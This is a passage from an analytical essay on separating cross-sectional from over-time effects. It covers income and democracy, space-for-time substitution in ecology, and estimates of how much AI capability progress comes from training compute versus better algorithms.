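Several economists replied that the method needed more variation than the data contained, because income and democracy both change slowly within a country, even over forty years. The standard error of the 0.010 estimate was 0.035, so its 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.06 to 0.08 and just included the original 0.072. Benedikt Heid, Julian Langer and Mario Larch (2012) used an estimator designed for slowly changing data and found a significant positive effect. Carles Boix (2011) extended the data back to the early nineteenth century and also found that income promoted democracy, even with country constants.

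Jess Benhabib, Alejandro Corvalan and Mark Spiegel (2011) objected to the treatment of the democracy scale. Many countries already have the highest or lowest possible score, and a fully democratic country cannot score higher however rich it becomes. Using newer income data and a method that accounted for these limits, they found a positive relation between income and democracy that remained when they included a constant for each country.

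Matteo Cervellati, Florian Jung, Uwe Sunde and Thomas Vischer (2014) accepted the average result but found opposite effects in two groups of countries. Higher income went with more democracy in countries that had never been colonies and with less democracy in former colonies, so an average near zero would be a poor forecast for either group.

These replies make it hard to claim that income has no effect on democracy, but they don't make the cross-country line a reliable forecast for the next few decades. If the effect takes a century to appear, or runs in opposite directions in different groups of countries, forecasts from the line will still be wrong for most countries over that period.

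### Warm places and warm years

Ecologists rarely have records long enough to show how a species responds to a changing climate. Many therefore compare places with different climates and use the warm places to predict how cool places will change as they warm. They call this space-for-time substitution. For instance, if a tree species grows faster in the warmer parts of its range, ecologists using this method would predict that warming will make it grow faster everywhere.

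Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, tested that prediction on ponderosa pines in the western United States. Tree rings suit this test because they record each tree's growth year by year. The researchers measured 339 trees at 23 sites and fitted a model to the years from 1900 to 1982, before a steady warming trend began. They estimated one slope from differences in average temperature between sites and another from differences between warm and cool years at the same site.

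The two slopes had opposite signs. Trees at warmer sites grew faster, but trees at a given site grew more slowly in warmer years. Perret and colleagues used each slope to predict growth from 1982 to 2015. The within-site slope predicted slower growth, which matched the observed trend well, while the between-site slope wrongly predicted faster growth. The between-site forecast was worse at sites that had warmed more, and at sites with more than about 0.5 °C of warming it was negatively correlated with observed growth.

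The gap widens in longer forecasts. Under a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, the between-site slope implied growth increases of up to 300%, whereas the within-site slope implied declines in most populations. The mismatch was smaller for rainfall. Trees grew faster at wetter sites and somewhat faster in wetter years, so a forecast based on differences between sites would have got the direction of change right but the amount wrong.

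Adaptation to local conditions probably explains the reversal. In the University of Arizona's *Scientists might be using a flawed strategy*, Evans said that a single tree's rings show how one set of genes fares in different years. Differences between sites result from slow evolution under different average conditions. The sites may also differ in soil or competition from other plants. A cool site that warms by two degrees keeps its old trees and soil, so it still differs from a site that was already two degrees warmer.

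It might come closer to doing so over many generations, if better-adapted trees spread or the local population evolved. But ponderosa pines live for 100 to 1,000 years, and Perret and colleagues doubt that either process can keep pace with current warming. They also warn that the within-site forecasts may be too optimistic, because trees can respond more strongly to conditions beyond any they have experienced. Dividing the species into its Pacific and interior varieties did not remove the mismatch.

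*Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* reports a similar problem for 39 bird species in the mountains of northern Europe. In counts from 1,756 survey routes between 1996 and 2018, bird numbers were associated with both climate differences between places and climate changes over time, but these effects often differed in direction, even within one species.

A study covering a far longer period had more success. Blois, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity*, used fossil pollen from eastern North America to trace which plants grew at each site over thousands of years. They used differences in climate to predict turnover, meaning how much the mix of plants differs between two places or two dates. They fitted one set of models to differences between places and another to differences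 between dates, then tested both on change over time. The models based on places were about 72% as accurate as those based on dates.

That result is useful where no long record exists, but it is a relative score and does not show how accurate either set was. The substitution did poorly for the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, when the climate changed little over time compared with its variation between places. To make a fair comparison, Blois and colleagues had to select data in which climate varied over a similar range across space and through time. *Unravelling insect declines*, a review of whether space can replace time, notes that other researchers have disputed conclusions from fossil pollen and that the evidence for the method overall is mixed.

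Banet and Trexler (2013), in *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, had clearer success with the bluefin killifish, a small fish of the Florida wetlands. They predicted how its population would respond when part of the marsh dried out. Models based on differences between sites did about as well as models based on changes over time, and sometimes better. The models worked best when predictions stayed within the range of the original data. After comparing their result with other studies, Banet and Trexler suggested that the method suits ecosystems where sites contain similar species, animals can move easily between sites, and the response follows its cause quickly.

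### What separated the successes from the failures

Much of the difference comes from how long each system had to adjust. Pines at a warm site descend from trees that survived there for many generations, and a country's institutions may have taken centuries to form. Comparisons between such sites or countries measure the result of a very long adjustment, but the forecasts covered only a few decades. Killifish numbers respond quickly to a drought, and the pollen record covers enough time for whole plant communities to move, so in those studies there was enough time for changes to match the differences between places.

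Household spending had the opposite mismatch, because a survey of one year's income includes many short-lived gains and losses, while the forecast was about a lasting rise. Averaging removes most of these fluctuations. In Friedman's eight surveys, which spanned six decades, average income and spending lay close to a single line except in 1944, although the individual families in each survey did not. This may also be why Ng and Gospodinov found a reasonably well-determined relation between consumption and income in long-run averages for 44 countries.

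No amount of data from the 1930s could include the effect of medicines that nobody had yet developed, so averaging would not have corrected the forecast of life expectancy. Comparisons between AI models from the same year likewise leave out the effect of methods that the whole field will learn later.

The range of the data also mattered. Banet and Trexler's models were most reliable within the conditions they had covered, while the pine forecasts based on differences between sites got worse as the climate moved further from its starting point. But a wide range across units is not enough if the units differ for reasons that will not change with the climate or with income. The pine sites covered a range of temperatures far wider than the forecast warming, and the forecast still had the wrong sign.

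Forecasters could have found several of these problems by using the cross-section to predict outcomes at a date for which they already had data. The 1950 spending line predicts 1901 poorly, and the pine forecast is wrong for the years after 1982. Such a test can show that a relation has shifted, but not how it will shift next. A demographer who had noticed in the 1930s that the life-expectancy curve was rising would still have had to guess how quickly medicine would improve.

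## How much of the progress over time does more compute explain when the recipe is held fixed?

When AI developers release a model in several sizes, they vary compute while holding the recipe nearly fixed. Meta, for example, trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 by much the same procedure on much the same text, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. The same-recipe slope is the rate at which performance rises with compute across such versions. Multiplying it by the growth of frontier compute gives the progress that developers would have made by buying more computing power without improving their recipe.

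Holding the recipe fixed gives the cleanest available estimate of compute's share of progress, short of training models specifically for the purpose. Two studies from late 2025 contain the slopes needed for this estimate. Based on either study, compute accounts for about half of the progress at the frontier, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

### A line for each family

Ruan and colleagues built their "observational scaling laws" on such families. A single public family usually has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve, so they looked for something that all their families had in common. They took eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of test scores that best capture the differences between models. One such average captured nearly 80% of the variation among the models, and three captured about 97%. These averages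 became the measures of capability in a model with two steps:

capability = family slope × log compute + family constant

log-odds of score on a harder task = weight × capability + constant

Only the line from log compute to the main capability measure differs between model families. Within families, this straight line had an R² above 0.9, meaning that it accounted for over 90% of the variation in the measure.

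The lines also put models on a common scale, which is the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one. A Qwen1.5 model (from Alibaba) trained with 10²³ FLOP is about as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the Llama 2 equivalent is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen1.5's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.6 to 1.8 because its line is less steep.

Ruan and colleagues did not need release dates to make their predictions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their method predicts scores better than laws that use only compute or parameter count. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method by estimating several abilities for each family, but leaves for future work the case where slopes differ between families. None of this work divides progress over time into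 parts, which requires a scale on which models from many years have comparable scores.

### Three Llama families on one scale

Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, using 179 models that each had results on at least four of them. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and benchmark slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because predictions don't change if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the whole scale and reduce the slopes to match. To settle on one set, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 (March 2023) then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit is roughly the gap between those two models.

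Three model families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data to estimate the effect of compute within a family. The slope per unit of natural log compute was 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. At that average, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by scaling compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, compute increases only about 38-fold in the 29 months between the two releases.

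A single line fitted to all models with known compute, regardless of date or developer, had a slope of 0.22. Ho and colleagues consider this too high as an estimate of the effect of compute, because better recipes also contribute to it. If the correct slope is 0.168, a forecaster who used 0.22 would overstate the effect of compute by about 30%.

To turn the slope into a share of progress, one also needs the growth of frontier compute, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold a year. At 4.5 times a year, the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1.50 a year, so

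gain from compute = 0.168 × 1.50 = 0.25 units a year

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. More compute therefore accounts for about 46% of the rise. Ho and colleagues do not publish this percentage, which combines their slope with an outside figure for compute growth. If compute grew fivefold a year, the share would be 49%. The choice of model family changes the share more, from 33% with the Llama 3.1 slope to 55% with the Llama 2 slope.

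Ho and colleagues also tried to measure the other half, the progress that doesn't come from more compute, directly. They took models with about the same training compute, within a factor of 1.4 either way, and measured how fast the best of them improved over time. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year, somewhat more than the 0.3 from their main method. But the estimates for different amounts of compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6, often based on only six or seven models each, and Ho and colleagues trust them less than their main result.

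### Time horizons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the 50% time horizon instead. They wanted to know how a slowdown in compute would affect the horizon, and their theory required a particular relation between the two:

log time horizon = constant + slope × (log algorithmic efficiency + log training compute)

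If this is right, a family of models with one recipe should lie on a straight line, and families with different recipes should lie on parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They fitted one slope to 30 data points and allowed a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The common slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation that the constants left unexplained. (This R² of 0.906 describes the fit within families. It is not the share of progress over time that compute explains.)

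The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger versions had more parameters but no more data. Developers at the frontier have probably increased both. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a published formula to estimate each model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, from its parameters and data. They then calculated the least compute that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of parameters and data. When they used this in place of actual compute, the R² rose to 0.949.

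With an estimated slope of 0.454, ten times more compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times more compute. Compute at the frontier grows by roughly that much each year, so compute alone would have doubled the horizon about once a year. The horizon actually doubled about every seven months, so more compute explains 57% of the progress.

The same paper's estimate of algorithmic progress gives a similar share. A doubling every seven months raises the natural logarithm of the horizon by 1.19 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.265 in logarithms, which contributes 0.454 × 1.265 = 0.57. That leaves 0.61, or 52%, for compute. This share is again calculated from their figures, and they do not report it themselves. It is lower than 57% because the subtraction implies that compute grew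 3.9-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

It also covers only the compute used to train the models themselves. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute, so a slowdown in compute would eventually reduce both the progress from more training compute and the progress from better algorithms.

### How wide the margins are

The split can be written without the slope. If capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, then

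share due to compute = ln(yearly growth in compute) ÷ [ln(yearly growth in compute) + ln(yearly gain in efficiency)]

Compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, so the share of progress it explains depends on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues' wide range combines the 95% intervals of their three families. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. Anson Ho later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least compute with which any model had reached each level of capability, and averages the rates of decline.

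| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share due to compute | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Ho and colleagues, low end |
| 2× | 68% | Whitfill and colleagues, low end |
| 3.5× | 55% | Whitfill and colleagues, central |
| 6× | 46% | Ho and colleagues, central |
| 10× | 40% | Epoch AI, best guess |
| 37× | 29% | Whitfill and colleagues, high end |
| 50× | 28% | Ho and colleagues, high end |
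| 60× | 27% | MIRI, weighted average |

The share of progress that more compute explains changes slowly with the rate of efficiency gains, because it depends on logarithms. Even if efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, compute would still explain more than a quarter of the progress. It could explain nearly all of it only if recipes had barely improved, which is hard to believe given that the field went from GPT-4 to reasoning models in about a year and a half.

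The two central estimates agree less well than they seem to. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.85), with each unit of capability corresponding to 3.69 log units of horizon. This converts their Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 to 0.44, very close to Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454. But their average slope becomes 0.62, and the frontier's 0.55 units a year become a horizon that doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Ho and colleagues therefore have a steeper slope and a faster trend, and the two differences nearly cancel when the progress predicted by the slope is divided by the trend to get compute's share. With Whitfill and colleagues' slope and Ho and colleagues' trend, compute's share is 34%, and with the opposite combination it is 78%.

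### Weak points in the slopes

Most of this uncertainty comes from having so few families. All three families in Ho and colleagues' main estimate are Meta's, and four models are very few for fitting a line. Adding Qwen 2.5, which has a slope of 0.15, hardly changes the average. Whitfill and colleagues have two families, and several of their 30 points are scores for the same model on different benchmarks, so they have fewer than 30 independent observations. Neither study includes a model from the companies that have usually had the most capable models. Applying these slopes to OpenAI or Anthropic therefore assumes that, with the recipe fixed, more compute improves their models as much as it improved Meta's and Alibaba's.

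Llama 3.1 is the most puzzling family. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of its low slope, which they could not explain, but kept the family because, to their knowledge, Meta had not distilled the smaller versions. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It makes the small model better than its own training compute would suggest, which flattens the slope. The effect can be large. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

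*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the company used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. This may not have been distillation in the strict sense, but it gave the smaller models some benefit from the largest model's compute, which could explain part of the low slope. Without Llama 3.1, the average slope would be 0.19, and compute would account for 52% of progress instead of 46%.

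The fixed training data may distort the slope in the other direction. Llama 3.1's largest version saw about 39 tokens of text for each parameter and the smallest about 1,900. Meta trained the small model this long deliberately, because a small model with long training is cheap to run and performs well for its size, but this uses training compute inefficiently. Moving from the smallest to the largest version adds compute and also improves the balance between parameters and data, so some of the apparent gain from compute comes from the better balance. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with their formula, while Ho and colleagues used uncorrected training compute.

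Even after that correction, Whitfill and colleagues found that a curve that becomes less steep as compute rises fit the data better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972 against 0.949. They call this weak evidence. If the slope does fall as compute rises, an estimate based mostly on small models is too high for frontier models, and compute's share of the progress is below one half.

Their horizon measurements were also partly indirect. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other models' horizons from benchmark scores. If two model families seem to have the same slope on inferred horizons, that may only show that scores on the same benchmarks respond to compute in the same way.

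### The share has fallen as progress sped up

Compute's share of one half is an average over several years in which the pace of progress changed. Ho and colleagues searched for a break in the trend and placed one in April 2024. The frontier rose 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it. If compute contributed 0.25 units a year throughout, its share fell from 72% to 37%.

Time horizons changed in the same direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies that compute alone would double time horizons about every 370 days, so compute would explain 53%, 35% and 24% of the growth in these periods. The latest period is short, and METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

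One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their average slope is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, well below the rough figure of 15 from two Llama 2 models. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds about 6 points a year. That is over 40% of the annual rise of 14 points since reasoning models appeared, but it equals the entire annual rise of 6 points that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for models without reasoning. Better recipes would then have added nothing to those models, so even a slope of 9 is probably too steep for the largest models. That would fit the bend that Whitfill and colleagues found.

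Some recent gains came without more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. With the recipe held fixed, the drop in compute would have predicted a lower score, but GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead on Ho and colleagues' scale, a full year of progress at the average pace.

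## Can a regression on hundreds of models separate compute from time?

Only a few model families have a fixed recipe and known compute. A regression can use far more data, because it can include any model with a known score, training compute and release date. Researchers fit an equation with one term for compute and another for time:

capability = slope × log compute + yearly gain × release date + constant + remainder

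The yearly gain is meant to measure what better methods add when compute stays the same. One study fitted an equation of this kind to 231 language models and another to 809. Both attributed most of the progress at the frontier to compute. Those conclusions are less secure than one might expect from so many models, because compute rose over time and developers did not choose their compute at random.

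### Compute and date rise together

In the earlier toy example, the frontier gains 1.2 units a year while its compute grows by 0.6 of a tenfold step. A researcher with data only on frontier models can explain this with a slope of 1 and a yearly gain of 0.6. A slope of 2 with no yearly gain fits just as well, and so does a slope of 0 with a yearly gain of 1.2. Any slope and yearly gain that satisfy 0.6 × slope + yearly gain = 1.2 make the same predictions. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and more years of frontier data would not solve it as long as compute kept growing at the same rate.

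Some models use more or less compute than the trend predicts for their release date. If a model uses ten times as much compute as others of the same date, the date cannot explain the difference in capability. The fewer models depart from the trend, the less precisely the regression can estimate the slope for compute. Collinearity multiplies that slope's standard error by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between log compute and date. Compared with no correlation, a correlation of 0.5 makes the standard error 15% larger and a correlation of 0.95 makes it 3.2 times as large. At 0.95, a researcher would need about ten times as many models to make up for the lost precision.

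Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 231-model study, plots the models by date and size. Models became larger and better at the same time, so the chart alone can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues say they used the Llama families because compute and algorithmic innovations are so highly correlated that it is hard to attribute gains to either.

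### Nonsense correlations

Leaving out the date would remove the collinearity but create a worse problem. In 1926, the statistician G. Udny Yule asked why unrelated time series often seem closely related. In one example, he compared the death rate in England with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95, according to *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), a blog post that redraws Yule's chart. Both series had simply fallen over the period. The usual significance test treats each year as separate evidence, but when series change slowly, each year's values are close to those of the year before. The 46 years therefore provided little information beyond the fact that both series had declined.

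The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 that the problem can arise without steady trends. They studied random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A regression of one random walk on another, unrelated one will often look statistically significant, which economists call spurious regression.

Many training experiments have shown that compute improves AI models, so the relation between compute and capability is not spurious in Yule's sense. But a close fit between two rising series is poor evidence of how large the effect is. Frontier capability would probably also correlate strongly with Nvidia's revenue or the number of AI papers published each year.

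A researcher can guard against this by adding the release date to the regression. They can also compare changes instead of levels, by testing whether capability rose faster in years when compute grew faster. Both methods need compute to depart from its trend, and it does so very little among frontier models alone.

Researchers therefore include models far behind the frontier. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th percentile, and much of that spread is between models of similar age. This largely solves the problem of collinearity between compute and time. However, the spread exists because developers chose to train models of different sizes, for reasons that may be related to how good their methods were.

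### The estimate from 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used data from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, or prediction error. Their equation starts from a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more training data:

loss = A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ data^β

The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls. (The original law also has a constant for the loss that no model can avoid, which most of their versions omit.) They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as making the model and its training data larger by a fixed percentage each year. With this assumption, the data term becomes

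B ÷ data^β × e^(−β_year × years)

and the yearly rate of progress in using data is β_year ÷ β. The parameter term changes in the same way. An error in the estimated effect of scale, β, therefore also causes an error in the estimated rate of progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by testing how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose had an R² of about 0.91 on those models. Their main estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. In the first version of the paper, the 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, though they were sceptical of the fastest rates in that range.

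Part of this uncertainty arose because the equation's yearly terms for parameters and for data were hard to estimate separately. When one estimate was high, the other tended to be low, so neither term was statistically significant on its own. But when the researchers refitted the equation to resampled data, the sum of the two terms was positive about 95% of the time. They could therefore be fairly confident that methods had improved, but could not tell whether the improvement was in the use of parameters or of data.

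To estimate compute's share of progress, they combined this rate with an outside estimate that training compute had doubled every six months. From 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth.

They also calculated Shapley values, which average what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. By this method, compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains. The share depends on which two models are compared. It was about 93% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because compute rose extremely fast in those years. Between two models from 2012 and 2016, it was under 60%.

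Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that developers had scaled up their models and improved their algorithms at the same time, which made the two contributions hard to separate.

### Developers choose how far to scale

Whitfill (2025) raised a different objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In reality, some have better algorithms than others, and the data do not include the quality of each model's algorithms. Developers can judge this quality from small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use in the main training run, so the amounts they choose may depend on it.

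This is the omitted-variable problem that Mundlak faced with farm management, but here it distorts the estimated rate of progress as well as the slope. Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only the amount of data matters. Taking natural logarithms of the equation gives

log loss = constant − β × log data − β_year × years − β × hidden quality

A researcher who fits this equation without the last term attributes part of its effect to data. The size of the error depends on a ratio, s:

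s = covariance of hidden quality with log data ÷ variance of log data around its time trend

In a large sample, the estimated β equals the true β multiplied by (1 + s). Whitfill's result for the rate of progress is then

error in the rate = −(true rate + yearly growth of log data) × s ÷ (1 + s)

As long as s is greater than −1, the error has the opposite sign to s. If developers with better algorithms use more data, the regression exaggerates the benefit of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less, it overestimates algorithmic progress.

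The same algebra applies with compute in place of data. Suppose efficiency truly doubles every eight months and compute every six, so that compute accounts for 57% of progress. With s = 0.2, a researcher would estimate that efficiency doubles every 13 months and that compute accounts for 69% of progress. With s = −0.2, the estimates would be five months for efficiency and 46% for compute's share. In general, compute's estimated share is its true share multiplied by (1 + s), provided that compute grows at the same rate in the sample as at the frontier.

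Whitfill finds the sign of s hard to predict. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make s positive. But s could be negative if better algorithms led a company to use less data. Suppose Anthropic's algorithms were so much better than xAI's that Anthropic could release the better model with only a modest amount of data. If it only wanted to be ahead, it would have no reason to use more.

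Whitfill gauges the size of the problem by comparing two estimates of β. In experiments that DeepMind published in 2022, researchers trained models of many sizes with the same algorithms, so hidden quality could not influence the choice of scale. Those experiments and a later reanalysis put β at around 0.37. The regression on 231 models gave about 0.04 in its first version and 0.03 in the published one. Since the rate of progress is β_year ÷ β, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the regression overstates algorithmic progress about ninefold. He warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

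Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents were low and had another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Across much of that range, the curve from DeepMind's experiments has nearly the same slope as a scaling law with smaller exponents that OpenAI published in 2020. The two diverge mainly at lower and higher compute, where the regression had few models, so it was hard to tell a large exponent from a small one. They also considered whether leaving out the unavoidable loss had made their exponents low, but versions that included it gave very similar results.

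Their explanation is more plausible than selection as the main cause. OpenAI's scaling law also came from controlled experiments, and its compute exponent was 0.048, close to the 0.05 that the regression implies. An exponent that low can evidently occur without selection.

Whitfill's formula also makes it unlikely that selection caused the whole gap. To reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89. The regression estimated progress in using data at about 0.9 a year in logarithms, and Whitfill's simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. Given those figures, an s of −0.89 would put the true rate of progress at about −0.75 a year, meaning that algorithms had been getting much worse.

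Weaker selection could still bias the estimate substantially. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of correlations between hidden quality and the amount of data, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 231-model study. Whitfill set the true rate of progress in the simulations to 45% a year, about half of what the study found. The regression's average estimate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. So if better developers used moderately less data, the study's estimate could have been twice the true rate. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

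### What 809 models add

Mertens and colleagues' regression answers part of this objection by including a separate constant for each developer. It also includes a separate constant for each of three periods, so it does not assume that methods improve at a steady rate.

Most of the data came from Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models. Mertens and colleagues added commercial models from other sources and left out reasoning models, because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. The sample has fewer independent compute figures than its size suggests. On the leaderboard, 770 of the models are versions of only 211 base models, and a version without its own data figure was given its base model's figure.

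A tenfold increase in compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro (standard error 0.19, 95% interval roughly 0.4 to 1.2). Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), the shared constant rose by 0.69. That rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 and a half months apart, so the shared gain was about 3.5-fold a year. On a second benchmark, which tests mathematics, the shared gain was 11-fold over the whole span.

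The differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even after adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. Across all models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, while compute, date and developer together left 47% unexplained.

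These unexplained differences leave room for Whitfill's objection, because a developer may try several recipes in small experiments and scale up the best one.

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the effect of compute had changed over time. The slope was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The increases were not statistically significant, but their standard errors were 0.17 and 0.19, so the test could have missed a substantial change. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth time trend made little difference to the main results.

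### How much frontier progress came from compute?

The best-known result of the 809-model study is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The models' MMLU-Pro scores, adjusted for random guessing, were 30.2% and 84.6%. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

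These percentages describe the level that each model reached, and they do not measure compute's share of the rise from one to the other. For the rise, the study has a separate calculation in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Change of developer | +0.3 |
| Model-specific differences | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. By this calculation, the increase in compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

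The result depends on how much compute grew between the two models. Llama 2 70B used about 10^23.9 FLOP, and the study puts GPT-4.5 at about 10^27.6, a roughly 5,000-fold increase. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That implies compute grew about 200-fold a year between the two models, while frontier compute was growing four- to sixfold a year.

One reason for the discrepancy is that Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period. Ho and colleagues' score for GPT-4 converts to about 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 113.6 for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 would almost certainly have led the first period if the data had included it at its actual release date, so it must be missing from that period, whether because the researchers lacked its score or compute or because they gave it a later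 date. The comparison starts from a model trained with much less compute than GPT-4 and ends with one of the largest models of its time.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. When they left out all models with such estimates, the best model of the last period was DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That increase contributed 1.5 in log-odds. The corresponding table gives the total gain as 2.5, but the two models' scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, differ by only 1.8 in log-odds. Using 1.8, compute still accounts for about four-fifths of the gain, but this comparison also starts from Llama 2 70B.

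Compute's share is lower if frontier compute grew at a more typical rate. At 4.5-fold a year, it would have grown about 11.5-fold, or 1.06 tenfold steps, between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Multiplying by the slope of 0.79 gives a gain of 0.84 from compute, compared with 0.69 from shared progress, so compute's share is 55%. Mertens and colleagues do not report this figure, which combines their coefficients with Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth. The 55% share is close to the shares of about one half from families with a fixed recipe.

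The 55% is not precise either. The study repeats the regression for ten major developers and then splits their models at the median amount of compute. The same calculation for each sample gives very different results:

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Rise in shared constant | Shared efficiency gain | Compute's share at 4.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5× | 55% |
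| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2× | 75% |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7× | 82% |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51× | 38% |

The shared gain is small where the slope is steep and large where it is shallow, as one would expect if the regressions could not fully separate compute from time. The rise in the shared constant was not statistically significant for major developers as a whole or for their smaller models, so the 75% and 82% figures are especially uncertain.

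The estimated share of progress due to compute is lowest for the larger models, which are the most relevant to the frontier. Extra compute may help less at large scale, or the estimate may be low because the compute figures for large commercial models are often guesses. Random errors in measured compute flatten the slope, just as temporary changes in income flattened Friedman's spending lines, and the regression then attributes more of the progress to time. A sample of 61 models is too small to show which explanation is right.

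### Removing the release date from test scores

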